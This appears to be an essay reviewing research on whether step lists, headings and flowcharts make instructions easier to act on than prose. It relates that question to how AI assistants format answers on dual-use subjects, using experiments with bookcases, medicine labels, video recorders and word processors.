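# Does Formatting Make Information More Actionable? Steps, Checklists and Headings in AI Answers on Dual-Use Subjects

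## The question, and why layout might matter

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude often answer how-to questions with numbered steps, bullet points, headings and bold type. On most subjects, all that matters is whether people like reading that style. But some knowledge serves both legitimate and harmful ends, and on those subjects developers face the question of whether numbered steps, by themselves, make information easier to act on than the same information in a paragraph. If they do, an assistant might reasonably drop the steps when a subject is risky. If they don't, dropping them would make answers worse for honest users without protecting anyone.

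Any answer has to distinguish formatting from operational detail, though the two usually appear together. *Formatting* is the visible arrangement of a text, including its numbering, bullets, headings, tables, bold type and line breaks. *Operational detail* is the content a person needs in order to act, such as specific actions, amounts, conditions, and checks that a step has worked. A bulleted list may contain no operational detail, even though a plain sentence can contain plenty ("simmer the potatoes for twelve minutes, and stop when a knife slides out clean").

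### Actionability, dual-use and uplift

*Actionability* is how far a text enables its reader to carry out a task. Researchers measure it by watching people attempt the task or by asking raters to judge the text, and the two methods can give different results. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) publishes one rating tool for health communication, the Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool (PEMAT). AHRQ's *What Is the PEMAT?* defines material as actionable when people of varied backgrounds and levels of health literacy can identify what they can do from it, which is easier than doing it. AHRQ also warns that high-scoring material may be inaccurate or may fail with the patients who receive it.

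*Dual-use* knowledge has both legitimate and harmful uses. According to *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026), the US Office of Technology Assessment coined the term in the 1990s for technologies that underlay weapons of mass destruction but also had peaceful uses. Specialists in arms control and export control still mostly use it to mean "civilian and military". A looser sense covers anything with a benign main purpose and a possible harmful one. This sense fits AI assistants better, but it is very broad. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls scientific knowledge "commonly dual-use", since the techniques behind medicines and industrial chemicals can also support harmful applications.

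*Uplift* is the gain in what people can do with an AI system compared with what they can do without it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological safety evaluations, describes the common design, in which one group of participants gets AI tools and a control group gets basic internet access. That baseline is changing because search engines now build AI into their results. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares differing definitions of uplift. Researchers at the think tank RAND count any increase in human performance from access to AI, while the UK AI Safety Institute ties uplift studies to what bad actors might do in the real world. In rare cases, OpenAI has used the term for improvement between one model version and the next.

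### Three sets of instructions for one bookcase

A flat-pack bookcase shows how to pull formatting and detail apart. Here is a set of assembly instructions in complete prose:

> Stand the top and bottom boards on edge between the two side panels, with all the unpainted edges facing the back. Drive two 50 mm screws through each side panel into the end of each board, eight in all, and stop when each head is level with the surface, because driving it deeper splits the chipboard. Lay the frame on its front and measure both diagonals. If they differ by more than 3 mm, push the two corners on the longer diagonal towards each other until the lengths match. Then nail on the back panel, with a nail every 10 cm.

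The same content makes a set of complete steps:

1. Stand the top and bottom boards on edge between the two side panels, with all the unpainted edges facing the same way; that will be the back.
2. Drive two 50 mm screws through each side panel into the end of each board, eight in all, and stop when the head sits level with the surface, because chipboard splits if you go on.
3. Lay the frame on its front and measure both diagonals.
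4. If they differ by more than 3 mm, push the two corners on the longer diagonal towards each other until the lengths match.
5. Nail on the back panel, with a nail every 10 cm.

And here are bare steps, with key details missing:

1. Arrange the boards and side panels.
2. Screw the frame together.
3. Make sure the frame is square.
4. Attach the back panel.

Suppose one group of people builds the bookcase from the complete prose, a second from the complete steps, and a third from the bare steps. The first two groups have the same content, so any difference in their speed or errors comes from the layout. The second and third groups both work from numbered lists, so a difference between them comes mostly from the content, though the bare list is also shorter. A novice would probably do better with the complete prose than with the bare steps, because the bare steps leave out which way the boards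 face, how far to drive the screws, and how to check that the frame is square by measuring the diagonals.

Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, call two representations informationally equivalent if a person could infer everything in either one from the other. They are computationally equivalent if, in addition, any inference that is quick and easy from one is as quick and easy from the other. The complete prose and the complete steps are informationally equivalent, because although the steps drop the word "Then" from the last sentence, the number 5 shows the order. The layout question is whether they are also computationally equivalent. The bare steps are not even informationally equivalent to the complete versions, since nobody could infer "3 mm" from them.

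Everyday experience rarely lets us compare the same information in different layouts. A friend might write, "screw it together, square it up, nail the back on," while an assistant answers the same request with complete, numbered steps. The assistant's version is plainly easier to use, and people credit the numbering because it is the most visible feature. But the added details, such as the eight screws and the two diagonal measurements, may explain the entire difference.

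### Why writers change both at once

Writers tend to add content when they turn prose into steps. Each numbered step needs an action, and a gap that went unnoticed in a paragraph becomes obvious in a list.

Official writing advice also combines formatting with content. W3C's *Cognitive Accessibility Design Pattern*, from the consortium that sets web standards, tells writers to separate each instruction. Under that heading, it recommends both formatting (numbers and lists) and content (every step, even those that seem obvious). Microsoft's *Procedures and instructions checklist* puts "Use numbered steps" in the same list as reminders to include the action that completes a procedure and to make clear where each action takes place. It also tells writers to omit unnecessary details, so converting a text into steps can remove information as well as add it. A writer who follows either guide will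 produce a better procedure but won't learn which advice improved it.

Layout and content are also hard to separate in the PEMAT's rating criteria. One item is whether a text breaks any action into "manageable, explicit steps". AHRQ's examples suggest that this depends on content, although the wording sounds like it is about layout. The instruction "Eat less salt" fails. A short run of ordinary sentences passes without any numbering, because it sets a limit of one teaspoon a day, advises checking nutrition labels and asking restaurants for low-salt options, and avoids words such as "regularly" that leave the reader to guess.

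A document can also be attractively presented and contain no usable procedure. Hovde (2022), in *Procedural Knowledge and Discourse in Technical Communication*, describes the comic book that Google released in 2008 to introduce its Chrome browser. The drawings and casual language made it easy to read, but it explained the thinking behind the browser's design and left out how to use it. Hovde distinguishes documentation that is merely friendly, like this comic, from documentation that follows the user's task.

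### What a procedure contains

*The Logical and Rhetorical Construction of Procedural Discourse* (Farkas, 1999) gives an account, which technical writers still draw on, of what makes a text a procedure if numbering doesn't. In this account, procedural instructions, which tell a reader how to carry out a task in order, describe states of a system and the actions that lead from one state to another. The desired state is the goal, a prerequisite state has to hold before work can begin, and interim states are the milestones on the way. Unwanted states, which the reader should avoid or get out of, arise from errors, malfunctions and conflicts with other systems. The actions include the reader's own, the system's responses, and unplanned external events.

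Farkas illustrates this with a climb of Mount Rainier. The summit is the desired state; decent weather, proper equipment and reasonable fitness are prerequisites; and reaching Camp Muir by evening is an interim state. Being lost is an unwanted state, which the climber can recognize by certain signs, and a storm is an external event. Farkas argues that any guidebook to the mountain has to describe these things, whatever its layout.

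The bookcase instructions fit the scheme. The finished bookcase is the desired state, and the square frame is an interim state. Split chipboard and a crooked frame are unwanted states, and the reader learns how to avoid the first and correct the second. The complete prose and the complete steps both contain all of this, but the bare steps leave out most of it. They include the interim state ("square") but no way to recognise it, and they omit the unwanted states.

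Farkas's analysis also indicates that a list of steps isn't necessarily detailed. He writes that the numbered list of short commands familiar from software help can be "complete and explicit or sparse and inferential." The format does reliably help readers keep their place, which is harder in long paragraphs.

### Reading, acting and finding one's place

Keeping one's place matters because people seldom read a whole procedure and then do the whole job. In *The Processing of Procedural Texts*, a review of psychological models of how people follow written instructions, Heurley and Ganier describe a repeated cycle. The user reads a short segment, works out what it means, carries it out, and then has to find the right spot in the text again.

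Larkin and Simon's analysis of search gives a rough idea of how long that return takes. They reason that finding an item in sequential text with no index means searching down the sequence, and that the time this takes depends heavily on the sequence's length. Their main interest was diagrams, which group related information at one location. A numbered list is still a sequence, but its numbers serve as an index, so a reader who remembers finishing step 8 can go straight to step 9.

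Suppose a procedure has *n* sentences, one action each, and a reader goes back to the top after every action and reads down to the next. After action *i* the reader rereads *i* finished sentences, so the total reread is 1 + 2 + … + (*n* − 1), or *n*(*n* − 1)/2. That is 10 sentences for the five-step bookcase and 91 for a procedure of 14 steps, where numbering would reduce the work to 13 quick glances at a number. People remember roughly where on the page they were, so the real saving must be smaller, but the benefit of numbering probably still grows faster than the length of the task.

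Cognitive load theory explains why wasted searching might cause errors as well as delay. Working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about, can handle only a few new items at a time. Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas (2019), in *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design*, separate two sources of strain on it. Intrinsic load comes from the complexity of the material relative to what the person already knows, and it changes only if one of those changes. Extraneous load comes from how the material is presented and what that makes the learner do. Searching a paragraph for the next action adds extraneous load. Understanding why a frame with unequal diagonals is crooked involves intrinsic load, which numbering the steps does not reduce.

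Cognitive load theory is about learning, which is different from following a recipe once. Sweller and colleagues also concede that many of the classic experiments didn't try to compare load directly. When researchers saw the predicted learning gains, they took them as support for the theory. So the theory is useful for generating predictions about layout, but it is rather weak evidence that those predictions are true.

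Instructions that help people perform a task may not help them learn it. Duggan and Payne (2001), in *Interleaving reading and acting while following procedural instructions*, had 32 students operate a simulated video recorder through tasks of 14 steps each. The program showed either one instruction at a time or a chunk of three or four, then hid the text while the student acted. When reading in chunks, students made about three times as many errors and worked more slowly. But when they later repeated the tasks without instructions, they were faster and made fewer errors on the ones they had read in chunks. The experiment varied how much people read at once and did not compare lists with paragraphs. Still, if a numbered list encourages people to take one step at a time, the results suggest that it helps them complete a procedure but may leave them remembering less of it.

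*Using Instructions in Procedural Tasks* (Eiríksdóttir and Catrambone, 2007) reports a broadly similar result for knot-tying. Eighty students attempted two macramé knots and received detailed instructions before the attempt, during it, a few minutes into it, or not at all. On the first attempt, students who had the instructions from the start finished faster than those who got them late. A week later, with only pictures of the finished knots, all four groups took about the same time. Eiríksdóttir and Catrambone acknowledge that the knots may have been too easy to show a lasting difference. For dual-use information, the first attempt is arguably the main concern, because a person who has the text doesn't need to memorise it.

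### What the theory predicts

All the predictions follow from one idea: layout makes the next instruction cheaper to find and leaves its content alone.

Layout should therefore help most with long sequences, which have the most text to search. It should also help when people are interrupted, because they have to find their place again after half forgetting it. Professional advice already assumes both effects. Ganier (2004), in *Contribution of cognitive psychology to the design of procedural instructions*, recommends numbered lists because they make it easier to switch between text and task. Georgia Southern University's *Example of Clarity/Context in Online Courses* warns course designers that paragraphs make students reread to find the next step, but it reports no experiment.

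When the reader's next step depends on what has just happened, a layout that displays the branches ought to save a lot of searching, but a numbered list is the wrong layout for this. Farkas points out that with many conditions the reader has to jump around the list so much that it is little use, and recommends a flowchart. So the prediction is that a layout helps when it matches the structure of the task, not simply that steps work better than prose.

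Separate steps should help readers with limited working memory more than others, which is W3C's reason for separating each instruction. They should also help novices more, because, as Sweller and colleagues stress, the limits of working memory apply to new information and effectively vanish for material a person already knows well. An experienced furniture builder could use the complete prose about as easily as the steps. For very short tasks, layout should make little difference to anyone. Farkas gives the example of a notice on an office photocopier, written as a chatty paragraph. Steps would have been more efficient, but the job was so simple that most people wouldn't need to consult the notice while doing it.

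Layout should do little when the obstacle is something other than finding the next instruction. The clearest case is missing knowledge, as with the bare steps. Larkin and Simon expected the form of a representation to affect search and recognition much more than inference, so a reader who can't work out what a measurement means will be stuck in either format. Layout also can't supply missing materials, such as the eight screws. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, the particular danger of automated science comes from a system that combines knowledge with planning, procurement and physical execution. A written answer supplies only knowledge and perhaps a plan, however neatly it is laid out.

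The remaining obstacle is manual skill. Farkas (2015), in *Designing and Writing Procedures*, gives the example of shucking an oyster, where even video struggles to convey how to hold the shell, where to put the knife point and how to twist. Numbering the written steps would not make the twist clearer. Hovde compares learning such a skill to learning an instrument, where music theory helps but only instruction and practice produce music. Skill that is hard to put into words and mostly learned by watching and practising is called tacit knowledge, and laboratory work also depends on it.

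Novices should gain most from layout, because everything is new to them, but they are also the people most likely to lack background knowledge, materials and practical skill. Experts lack fewer of these things and need numbered steps less. Formatting alone should therefore rarely decide whether someone succeeds at a difficult practical task, though it could matter for a long task made up of easy steps.

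If layout works by helping people keep their place, it should reduce skipped, repeated and out-of-order steps, but not errors that come from missing information, such as how tight a part needs to be. If an experiment found that numbered steps reduced the second kind of error, that would be a reason to suspect that someone had added content along with the numbers.

An early test of design principles from cognitive theory gives reason for caution. In *Structuring Information Interfaces for Procedural Learning*, Zacks and Tversky (2003) drew on theories of how people perceive events for the principle that a procedure should be presented as a hierarchy, organised around objects and the actions on them. They also added graphics to text. The principles received only partial support in two tasks, assembling a musical instrument and building a model, and they concluded that designers still need to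 test and revise their designs.

### The evidence is indirect

A direct test would give people the same dual-use information in prose and in steps, then measure what they could do with it. Nobody appears to have published such a test. One that used seriously hazardous material would be hard to run safely, and its results would be awkward to release. The case that layout matters therefore has to rest on evidence from related questions, and each kind of evidence is incomplete in a different way.

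Experiments on ordinary instructions come closest to isolating layout, but they test tasks such as programming a video recorder. Field studies of checklists in hospitals and cockpits involve high stakes and real interruptions, but the users are already trained. Uplift trials cover hazardous fields, but they compare people who have an AI system with people who don't, so they can't separate the effect of formatting from the effects of content and the chance to ask follow-up questions. Measurements of assistants' formatting, and of the preferences that shape it in training, can explain why models write in lists but don't show whether people act better on them. Safety policies and grading rubrics record what developers regard as dangerous detail. These include the standards behind safe-completion, OpenAI's method of training a model to give the most helpful answer within safety limits rather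 than choose between complying and refusing. They are evidence of expert judgement, and raters can mistake a tidy answer for a usable one.

Researchers also disagree about what uplift trials should establish. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* asks for a strict threshold (*p* below 0.005) before anyone announces a new causal effect. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports that, after trying out a protocol on volunteers, its researchers gave up on formal hypothesis testing for such studies and recommended documenting how participants use the system. Such a record could show whether people return to the numbering as they work, but attributing a difference in success to the numbering would take a trial that randomised the layout and kept the words the same.

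## Experiments comparing lists, headings and flowcharts with paragraphs

Psychologists have compared layouts for texts on ordinary subjects since at least the 1970s, keeping the information roughly constant. They have tested medicine labels, rules about who must sign a form, and, most recently, summaries written by AI. Lists beat paragraphs more often than not, but the size and even the direction of the difference depend on the kind of text and on what the experimenters measured.

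### Medicine labels and headings

Instructions for taking medicine suit these experiments because they are short, people have to act on them, and the same facts can be written as either a paragraph or a list. *List Formats Improve Medication Instructions for Older Adults* (Morrow, Leirer and Altieri, 1995) found that lists worked better than paragraphs, although the version readers preferred was not the one they recalled best. *The Influence of List Format and Category Headers on Age Differences in Understanding Medication Instructions* (Morrow and colleagues, 1998) also varied headings. It found that lists helped comprehension and recall, but headings sometimes impaired them.

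The result on headings counts against treating lists and headings as a single helpful style, as assistants tend to do. Length may partly explain the result. On a six-line label, the heading "Dose" above "take one tablet" adds a line but no information, whereas in a 40-page manual it could save a long search. Hartley and Trueman, in *The effects of changes in layout and changes in wording on preferences*, cite considerable research showing that readers search well-designed text faster than standard text.

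The video-recorder experiment by Duggan and Payne also partly tested headings. Half of the instructions had a title over each group of three or four steps, such as "Cancelling the Timer Programmes", along with extra linking and explanatory words, and the other half had neither. Students spent longer reading the fuller version, about 135 seconds per task against 109, but their errors and speed were much the same, both with the instructions and later without them. The titles and extra words were always used together, so one might have helped while the other hurt. Duggan and Payne suspect that the changes were too subtle to matter.

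The effect of headings may also depend on what readers already know. Duggan and Payne describe a 1996 experiment in which McNamara and colleagues added connecting words and topic headings to texts on heart disease and the traits of mammals. The additions helped readers who knew little about the subject, but readers who knew a lot did better without them on questions that required inference or problem-solving, apparently because they had to work out the missing links. The texts were meant for learning, not for following as procedures, and the connecting words changed their content as well as their appearance. Subgoal labels, which are headings that name the purpose of the steps beneath them, can also add content, because the steps alone may not make that purpose clear.

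Morrow found a mismatch between preference and recall, so asking people which layout works may not show which one does. Hartley and Trueman had judges rate pages of instructional text that differed in layout, wording or both, and tried three ways of measuring the judges' preferences. They concluded that such ratings are useful as rough data but not reliable enough for fine judgements. AI companies train assistants partly on people's ratings of answers, so a layout can become common because raters like it, whether or not it helps them use the information.

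### Rules with conditions

Instructions are harder to put in a list when the next step depends on circumstances. American Institutes for Research's *Guidelines for Document Designers* (1981), a handbook for people who write public documents, gives the example of a form that you sign if you earn over $10,000, live in the city and are under 65, or are self-employed in the city. This could mean that being self-employed in the city is enough by itself, or that everyone who signs must earn over $10,000, live in the city, and be either under 65 or self-employed there. A self-employed resident aged 40 who earns $8,000 would sign under the first reading but not the second.

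The handbook's remedy is to put the conditions on separate lines, with a prominent "or" between the two groups. To lay out the rule this way, the writer has to decide which meaning is right, so the reader gets information that the original sentence did not contain. The two versions are therefore not informationally equivalent in Larkin and Simon's sense, and if an experiment compared them, part of the list's advantage would come from its added content.

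Reformatting can also remove information. To show the value of tables, the handbook converts a dense regulation about who may sign an application into a table with four rows, for partnerships, corporations, associations and government bodies, and a separate sentence for individuals. The new version is far easier to use, but it omits the regulation's account of which bodies count as governmental and its mention of amendments to an application. A town clerk who wanted to amend an application might still have to look up the original.

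With that caution, the experiments favour separating conditions. The American Institutes for Research handbook reports that Wright and Reid (1973), in *Written Information*, improved people's performance on instructions with complex conditions by listing the parts as separate statements. Changing the wording can also help. A 1980 study by Holland and Rose, also in the handbook, removed the ambiguity of "A, B, C, or D" by repeating the "or" between the items, without changing the layout. The handbook adds that most readers have little trouble with one or two conditions joined by a single "and" or "or", which is consistent with layout mattering little on very short tasks.

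Less evidence supports plain bullets. The handbook's guideline on giving items of equal standing the same grammatical form recommends bullets for such items, such as the documents to gather before filling in a tax form. American Institutes for Research found no research that tested that guideline directly, only studies of sentence structure that supported it indirectly. It also warns that too many lists in consecutive paragraphs make a document cluttered and choppy.

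In *The Comprehensibility of Printed Instructions and the Flowchart Alternative*, Kammann (1975) proposed a "two-thirds rule", that people on average understand about two-thirds of printed instructions, and considered flowcharts as a way to improve comprehension. A flowchart shows each condition as a fork, so the reader follows one branch and can ignore the rest.

A list can also handle forks by telling the reader to jump ("if the Reds won, go to line 6"), but this works poorly. In the mid-1970s, 200 people read rules that assigned six prizes to the possible outcomes of a three-team tournament, then answered questions about them. Some had a list with jumps, some a shortened version of that list, some nested paragraphs ("if this, then that, or else..."), and some a table of outcomes. Others saw diagrams of the same four versions. Comprehension was worst with the full list and best with the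 table, while the shortened list did about as well as the paragraphs. The gaps were widest on the complex questions. Readers did better when the lists with jumps were drawn as diagrams, but worse when the table was.

The tournament result suggests that neither lists nor paragraphs are always better. A vertical layout suits a dosage label, but it did no better than prose, or did worse, when readers had to jump around in it. The table probably did best because someone who knows the results of the games can look up the prize directly, without following the rules from the top.

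Holland and Rose (1981), in *A Comparison of Prose and Algorithms for Presenting Complex Instructions*, tested conditional instructions written as prose and as two kinds of "algorithm", a flowchart and a list of the same decisions. They expected algorithms to remove the main sources of difficulty in the prose, including "or" conditions, negatives and ambiguous punctuation. Readers who had practised with algorithms and received feedback found them easier to follow than prose, and algorithms generally helped when the condition was logically complex. The speed results were less clear and depended partly on whether the algorithm was a flowchart or a list.

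When people first saw an instruction, however, they were much faster and more accurate with prose than with algorithms. The handbook, which came from the same institute in the same year, omits this result and says that algorithms helped readers avoid nearly all the errors they made with prose. The omission matters because someone who asks an assistant a one-off question is usually seeing the answer for the first time, without practice or feedback. The result may not apply to numbered steps, which are much more familiar than flowcharts or decision lists. Still, it is evidence against the idea that adding structure always makes instructions easier to use straight away.

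### One step at a time, or several

The argument for numbering is mostly about readers who keep returning to the text, so it matters how often they return. Duggan and Payne ran several experiments on this. In the first, students who had read three or four steps at a time tended to do better later without the instructions. The correlation was moderate, about 0.35 for both errors and speed, where 0 means no relationship. In the last experiment, 40 students could consult all 14 steps whenever they liked. Half saw the instructions beside the simulated recorder, and the other half had to click a button to switch between the two.

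| How students read the instructions | Steps with an error, with instructions (of 14) | Total time, with instructions | Steps with an error, later without them | Time, later without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 0.6 | 170 s | 4.0 | 133 s |
| Three or four steps at a time | 1.6 | 226 s | 3.2 | 115 s |
| All steps, beside the recorder | 1.7 | 170 s | 3.5 | 110 s |
| All steps, behind a click | 1.8 | 207 s | 2.5 | 88 s |

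The first two rows come from the first experiment, averaged over the fuller and sparser wordings, and the last two come from the final experiment, so the procedure was the same only within each pair. In the final experiment, the click slowed students down while they had the instructions but did not reliably change how many errors they made. Afterwards, the students who had clicked did the tasks from memory 20% faster than the other group, with about one error fewer.

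Students in the click group opened the instructions 8.25 times per task on average, rather than once for each of the 14 steps, and carried out three-quarters of the steps as part of a run of two or more. This reduces the expected benefit of numbering, because people who remember a few steps at a time have less searching to do. A reader who consults *n* steps of unnumbered prose *m* times, at even intervals, and reads down from the top each time, rereads *n*(*m* − 1)/2 finished steps. For 14 steps, that is 91 if the reader goes back after every step, as before, and about 51 with 8.25 consultations. Numbering would still save much of that rereading. The saving could be larger when the text is easy to glance at, since the students with the instructions beside the recorder seem to have carried out fewer steps in runs.

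Between those two experiments, a version with 80 other students tested whether the benefit depends on people having to work something out. For some tasks the program lit up the correct button at every step, so students only had to click it. They then made almost no errors during training, but reading in chunks no longer helped them later. Without the lights, chunk readers averaged about 3.6 errors in the later test, and everyone else averaged more than 4. Duggan and Payne point out that online help could easily offer the same prompting. An assistant that gives one precise action per message would do something similar, and its user might finish the job with few errors but remember little of it.

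None of these students read a paragraph, so how a list would compare with prose depends on the pace the list encourages. A list might slow people down so that they take one step at a time, but it might equally let them skim several short steps before acting, which would produce the extra errors seen in the chunked condition.

### The same AI answer in two layouts

As of 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that gives people the same AI answer as a list or as prose and then measures whether they can carry out a task, though such an experiment would now be easy to run. The closest study is a master's thesis from the Politecnico di Milano, which tested how well people remembered AI summaries.

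In *The Product Manager and the AI Buffer*, Profeti and Pinzauti (2026) gave 24 people in their late teens to mid-thirties three articles of about 1,300 words each, on urban heat islands, gene editing and the semiconductor supply chain. Each article came with an AI-generated summary of about 250 words. Some readers got every summary as a paragraph, and the others got the same information as bullet points. Everyone saw one summary before reading its article, one during and one after. They then wrote down what they remembered and answered 14 multiple-choice questions per article, without access to the text. A separate group of 12 read the articles with no summary.

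Layout had no detectable effect on how well people answered questions about material in the summary, but timing had a large effect. Readers got 83% of these questions right when they saw the summary before the article, 57% when they could open it while reading and 64% when they saw it afterwards. Profeti and Pinzauti had predicted that paragraphs would help recognition or recall because they hold ideas together better, but the recognition scores did not support this prediction.

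The results gave more support to their other prediction about layout. Each summary contained two plausible but false statements, which reappeared as wrong options in the test. Readers of bullets chose an average of 1.06 of the two, compared with 0.58 for readers of paragraphs. Profeti and Pinzauti suggest that bullets separate a claim from its context, making it harder to remember later where the claim came from and whether the article supported it.

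The reported odds ratio for this difference is 5.93, where 1 would mean no difference, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.63 to 21.5. That interval is very wide, and the 5.93 is easy to misread. On average, the two groups chose 1.06 and 0.58 of two false statements, or 53% and 29%, which gives an odds ratio of about 2.8. The larger figure comes from a mixed-effects model, which allows for differences between individual readers and so tends to give bigger ratios than plain averages. With only 24 people split between the two layouts, a few unusually credulous readers in the bullet group could account for much of the gap.

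The finding needs repeating with more people, and preferably with instructions. If it held for instructions, it would complicate the worry that lists make risky information more usable, because bullets would make readers more likely to accept an answer's errors without helping them remember its correct information. That would give ordinary users with medical or household questions a reason to prefer prose whenever the assistant might be mistaken.

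Other recent experiments tested closely related questions. *Beyond One Output* (2026) compared a list with a graph for displaying many AI responses at once. The graph made people more accurate at judging which of two sets was more varied (by 0.12, with 36 participants), while the list was better for understanding a single set (by about 0.06, with 26 participants). People's preference for a layout was only weakly correlated with how much it improved their accuracy, and the correlation of 0.23 could easily have been chance. The better layout depended on the task, which fits the tournament experiment, where the best layout was the one that matched what readers had to find out.

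In *Scrollytelling as an Alternative Format for Privacy Policies* (2026), people answered questions about company privacy policies in several formats. A "nutrition label", modelled on the panel on food packaging, raised accuracy by 2.5 percentage points over scrollytelling, which presents text bit by bit as the reader scrolls. The choice of company made a much larger difference than the format. The odds of a correct answer were nearly five times as high for TikTok's policy as for OpenAI's, whatever the format. This comparison of content with layout is inexact, because the questions about one policy may have been harder than those about the other.

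In *Auto-Slides* (2025), 24 researchers rated slides above an AI chat for clarity, organisation and help with understanding a scientific paper. These were ratings, not test scores, and a chat differs from slides in much more than layout, so the result provides little evidence about lists.

Researchers can recruit enough people for a proper test. *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025) reports an experiment in which Google researchers randomly assigned 4,563 people to read either an original text or an AI-simplified version, then tested their comprehension. The 31 texts came from fields such as law, finance and biomedicine. Readers of the simplified versions rated the task 0.33 points easier on a five-point scale. This experiment changed the wording of the texts. An experiment that kept the wording fixed and randomly assigned people to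 read bullets or paragraphs would settle the comprehension question for most practical purposes.

### From understanding to doing

These experiments do not settle whether people act better on lists, because most of them measure comprehension, speed or recall on texts that take a few minutes to read. People who remember instructions better do not necessarily carry them out better. Duggan and Payne cite a 1995 experiment by Diehl and Mills, in which some people only read instructions for jobs such as setting an alarm clock or constructing a toy, while others did the job as they read. Those who only read remembered the text better, but those who had done the job were faster when everyone later had to do it. Similarly, in Duggan and Payne's middle experiments, the chunk readers recalled less of the wording but performed the procedure faster. A list that improves recall of a medicine label therefore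 may not make patients take the medicine more reliably.

The video-recorder experiments did measure performance, but on a device that made mistakes easy to recover from. A wrong button only produced a beep, and the student tried again. Duggan and Payne note that a wrong button on a real recorder would often have changed its state, so the user would have had to work out how to undo the change, and that small differences in errors could then become large differences in time.

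Students who read one step at a time made an error on about 4% of steps while they had the instructions, and those who read in chunks made one on about 11.5%. If a single error ruined the whole job and errors were independent across steps, the first group would have about a 56% chance of finishing 14 steps (0.96¹⁴) and the second about 18% (0.885¹⁴). Real tasks rarely meet these assumptions, because people notice and correct mistakes, and errors tend to cluster on the hard steps. But on a long procedure with few chances to recover, even a modest reduction in errors would be useful, whether it came from numbering or from more careful reading.

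Coscarelli and Schwen's *Effects of three algorithmic representations on critical thinking* (1979) compared students in an introductory university chemistry laboratory who received their instructions as flowcharts, lists or standard prose. This experiment comes closest to a long physical task, because unlike most of the others it involved real equipment and lasted for 10 sessions. The differences between the formats were complex and changed from session to session, and the study found no evidence that format affected critical thinking or final grades. Final grades are a blunt measure, since they may reflect much besides how well students followed instructions in the laboratory. Even so, if lists gave a large and steady advantage in practical work, 10 sessions should have been enough to show a clearer pattern.

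## Experiments that change what the instructions say

An experiment can also keep the layout fixed and change the words. In an early one at Cornell University, funded by the US Office of Naval Research, Schorr and Glock (1983, *Comprehending Procedural Instructions*) gave 68 students a construction kit and 16 instructions for building a toy loading cart. Students got the instructions as text, pictures or both. Within each of these three groups, half the students got explicit operational detail and half got a more general version.

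The two texts differed in their verbs. The explicit version told students to "connect" blocks, "slide" a rod through two others and "screw" the hubs together, while the general version told them to "assemble", "locate" and "adjust". Both texts had the same 16 numbered steps, the same names for parts and the same reminders about which way the tabs should face. The pictures in the explicit version showed each new part beside its final position, with an arrow, while those in the general version showed it already in place.

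Students with explicit instructions left fewer errors uncorrected (*p* = 0.021), and Schorr and Glock found no sign that this depended on whether they had text, pictures or both. The analysis implies a gap of roughly one error per student, if about half the students had explicit instructions. (The running text gives a much larger test statistic, 22.83, but this seems to have been copied by mistake from a different result.) Explicit instructions made no difference to how long the job took.

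One error per cart is a fair-sized effect for changing a few verbs, especially as the change was not very clean. In step 10, the general text uses the more precise verb, "slide", where the explicit text uses "attach". Some of the general wording is also odd English ("Locate the long rod through the two angle blocks"), so awkwardness may have caused some of the errors that Schorr and Glock attributed to vagueness.

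Both versions also left out the object's name until the last sentence, and several students decided they were building a toy car. Their models contained many errors. In Farkas's terms, these students did not know the desired state, and careful work on single steps could not make up for that. Removing more content hurts performance more. In the macramé experiment by Eiríksdóttir and Catrambone, the students who never saw detailed instructions did worst.

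### Explaining why a step is there

A writer can also add the reason for a step or an example of someone doing it. In *The Interaction of Principles and Examples in Instructions*, Catrambone and Wachman (1992) tested both additions on 61 students learning an unfamiliar word processor.

To delete text in the program, the user put the cursor at the start, chose "delete" from a menu, typed the last character of the unwanted text and pressed Enter. Each press of the character highlighted everything up to its next occurrence, so "airplane" needed one press of *e* and "telephone" needed three. All the students read a general instruction to type the final character repeatedly until the text was highlighted. Some also read the principle that the computer searches forward for the character. Some saw an example, either "airplane", which worked like the first word they would have to delete, or "telephone",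 which didn't.

| Example given | First word deleted, with principle | First word deleted, no principle | First word needing several presses, with principle | First word needing several presses, no principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the first task ("airplane") | 75.9 s | 31.0 s | 8.7 s | 16.5 s |
| Unlike the first task ("telephone") | 42.6 s | 60.6 s | 9.1 s | 10.2 s |
| None | 31.0 s | 79.5 s | 9.8 s | 13.0 s |

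Students given only the general instruction took about 80 seconds on the first word. Adding either the principle or the matching example cut that to 31 seconds, but adding both cut it only to 76, so more content isn't always better, even when all of it is correct. Catrambone and Wachman suspect that students given both lost time trying to reconcile an explanation of repeated presses with an example that needed only one.

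The benefit of the principle lasted longer. When students later met their first word that needed several presses, those who had read the principle took about 9 seconds on average, compared with about 13 seconds for the others (*p* = 0.006). The students who had seen only the matching example had been among the fastest at the start but were now the slowest. An example seems to help with tasks that resemble it, whereas people can apply a principle to tasks they haven't seen.

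Each group had only 9 to 11 students, so any single figure in the table could be due to chance. Students couldn't look at the instructions while they worked. If they got stuck, they had to reread the section and start the task again, which is harder than having an answer open on the screen. Catrambone and Wachman admit that the original instruction was poorly worded. Changing it to "Type the character one or more times" might have removed most of the confusion, and therefore most of the advantage of the principle.

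The longest delays in the experiment came in the second task, which was to delete a sentence. Group averages ran from 104 to 242 seconds because students didn't realise that a full stop could be the character to type, and neither the principle nor the examples made this clear. Once students had worked it out, the next deletion took between 13 and 31 seconds. Better numbering would not have helped them, because the instructions didn't contain the fact they needed.

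Catrambone and Wachman cite LeFevre and Dixon (1986) to support the expectation that learners whose example fits the task will attend more to the example and less to the written instruction. This is convenient, but it is likely to cause mistakes when the example only appears to fit.

Explanation also has a limit that better writing can't remove. In *When instructions don't help*, Rosedahl, Serota and Ashby (2021) told people the best strategy for sorting items into categories. This helped when the categories followed a rule that people could apply by reasoning in words, but not with "information-integration" categories, which require combining several features at once in a way that is hard to describe. That kind of judgement seems to need practice, however complete the instructions are.

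### Easy to use, or good for learning

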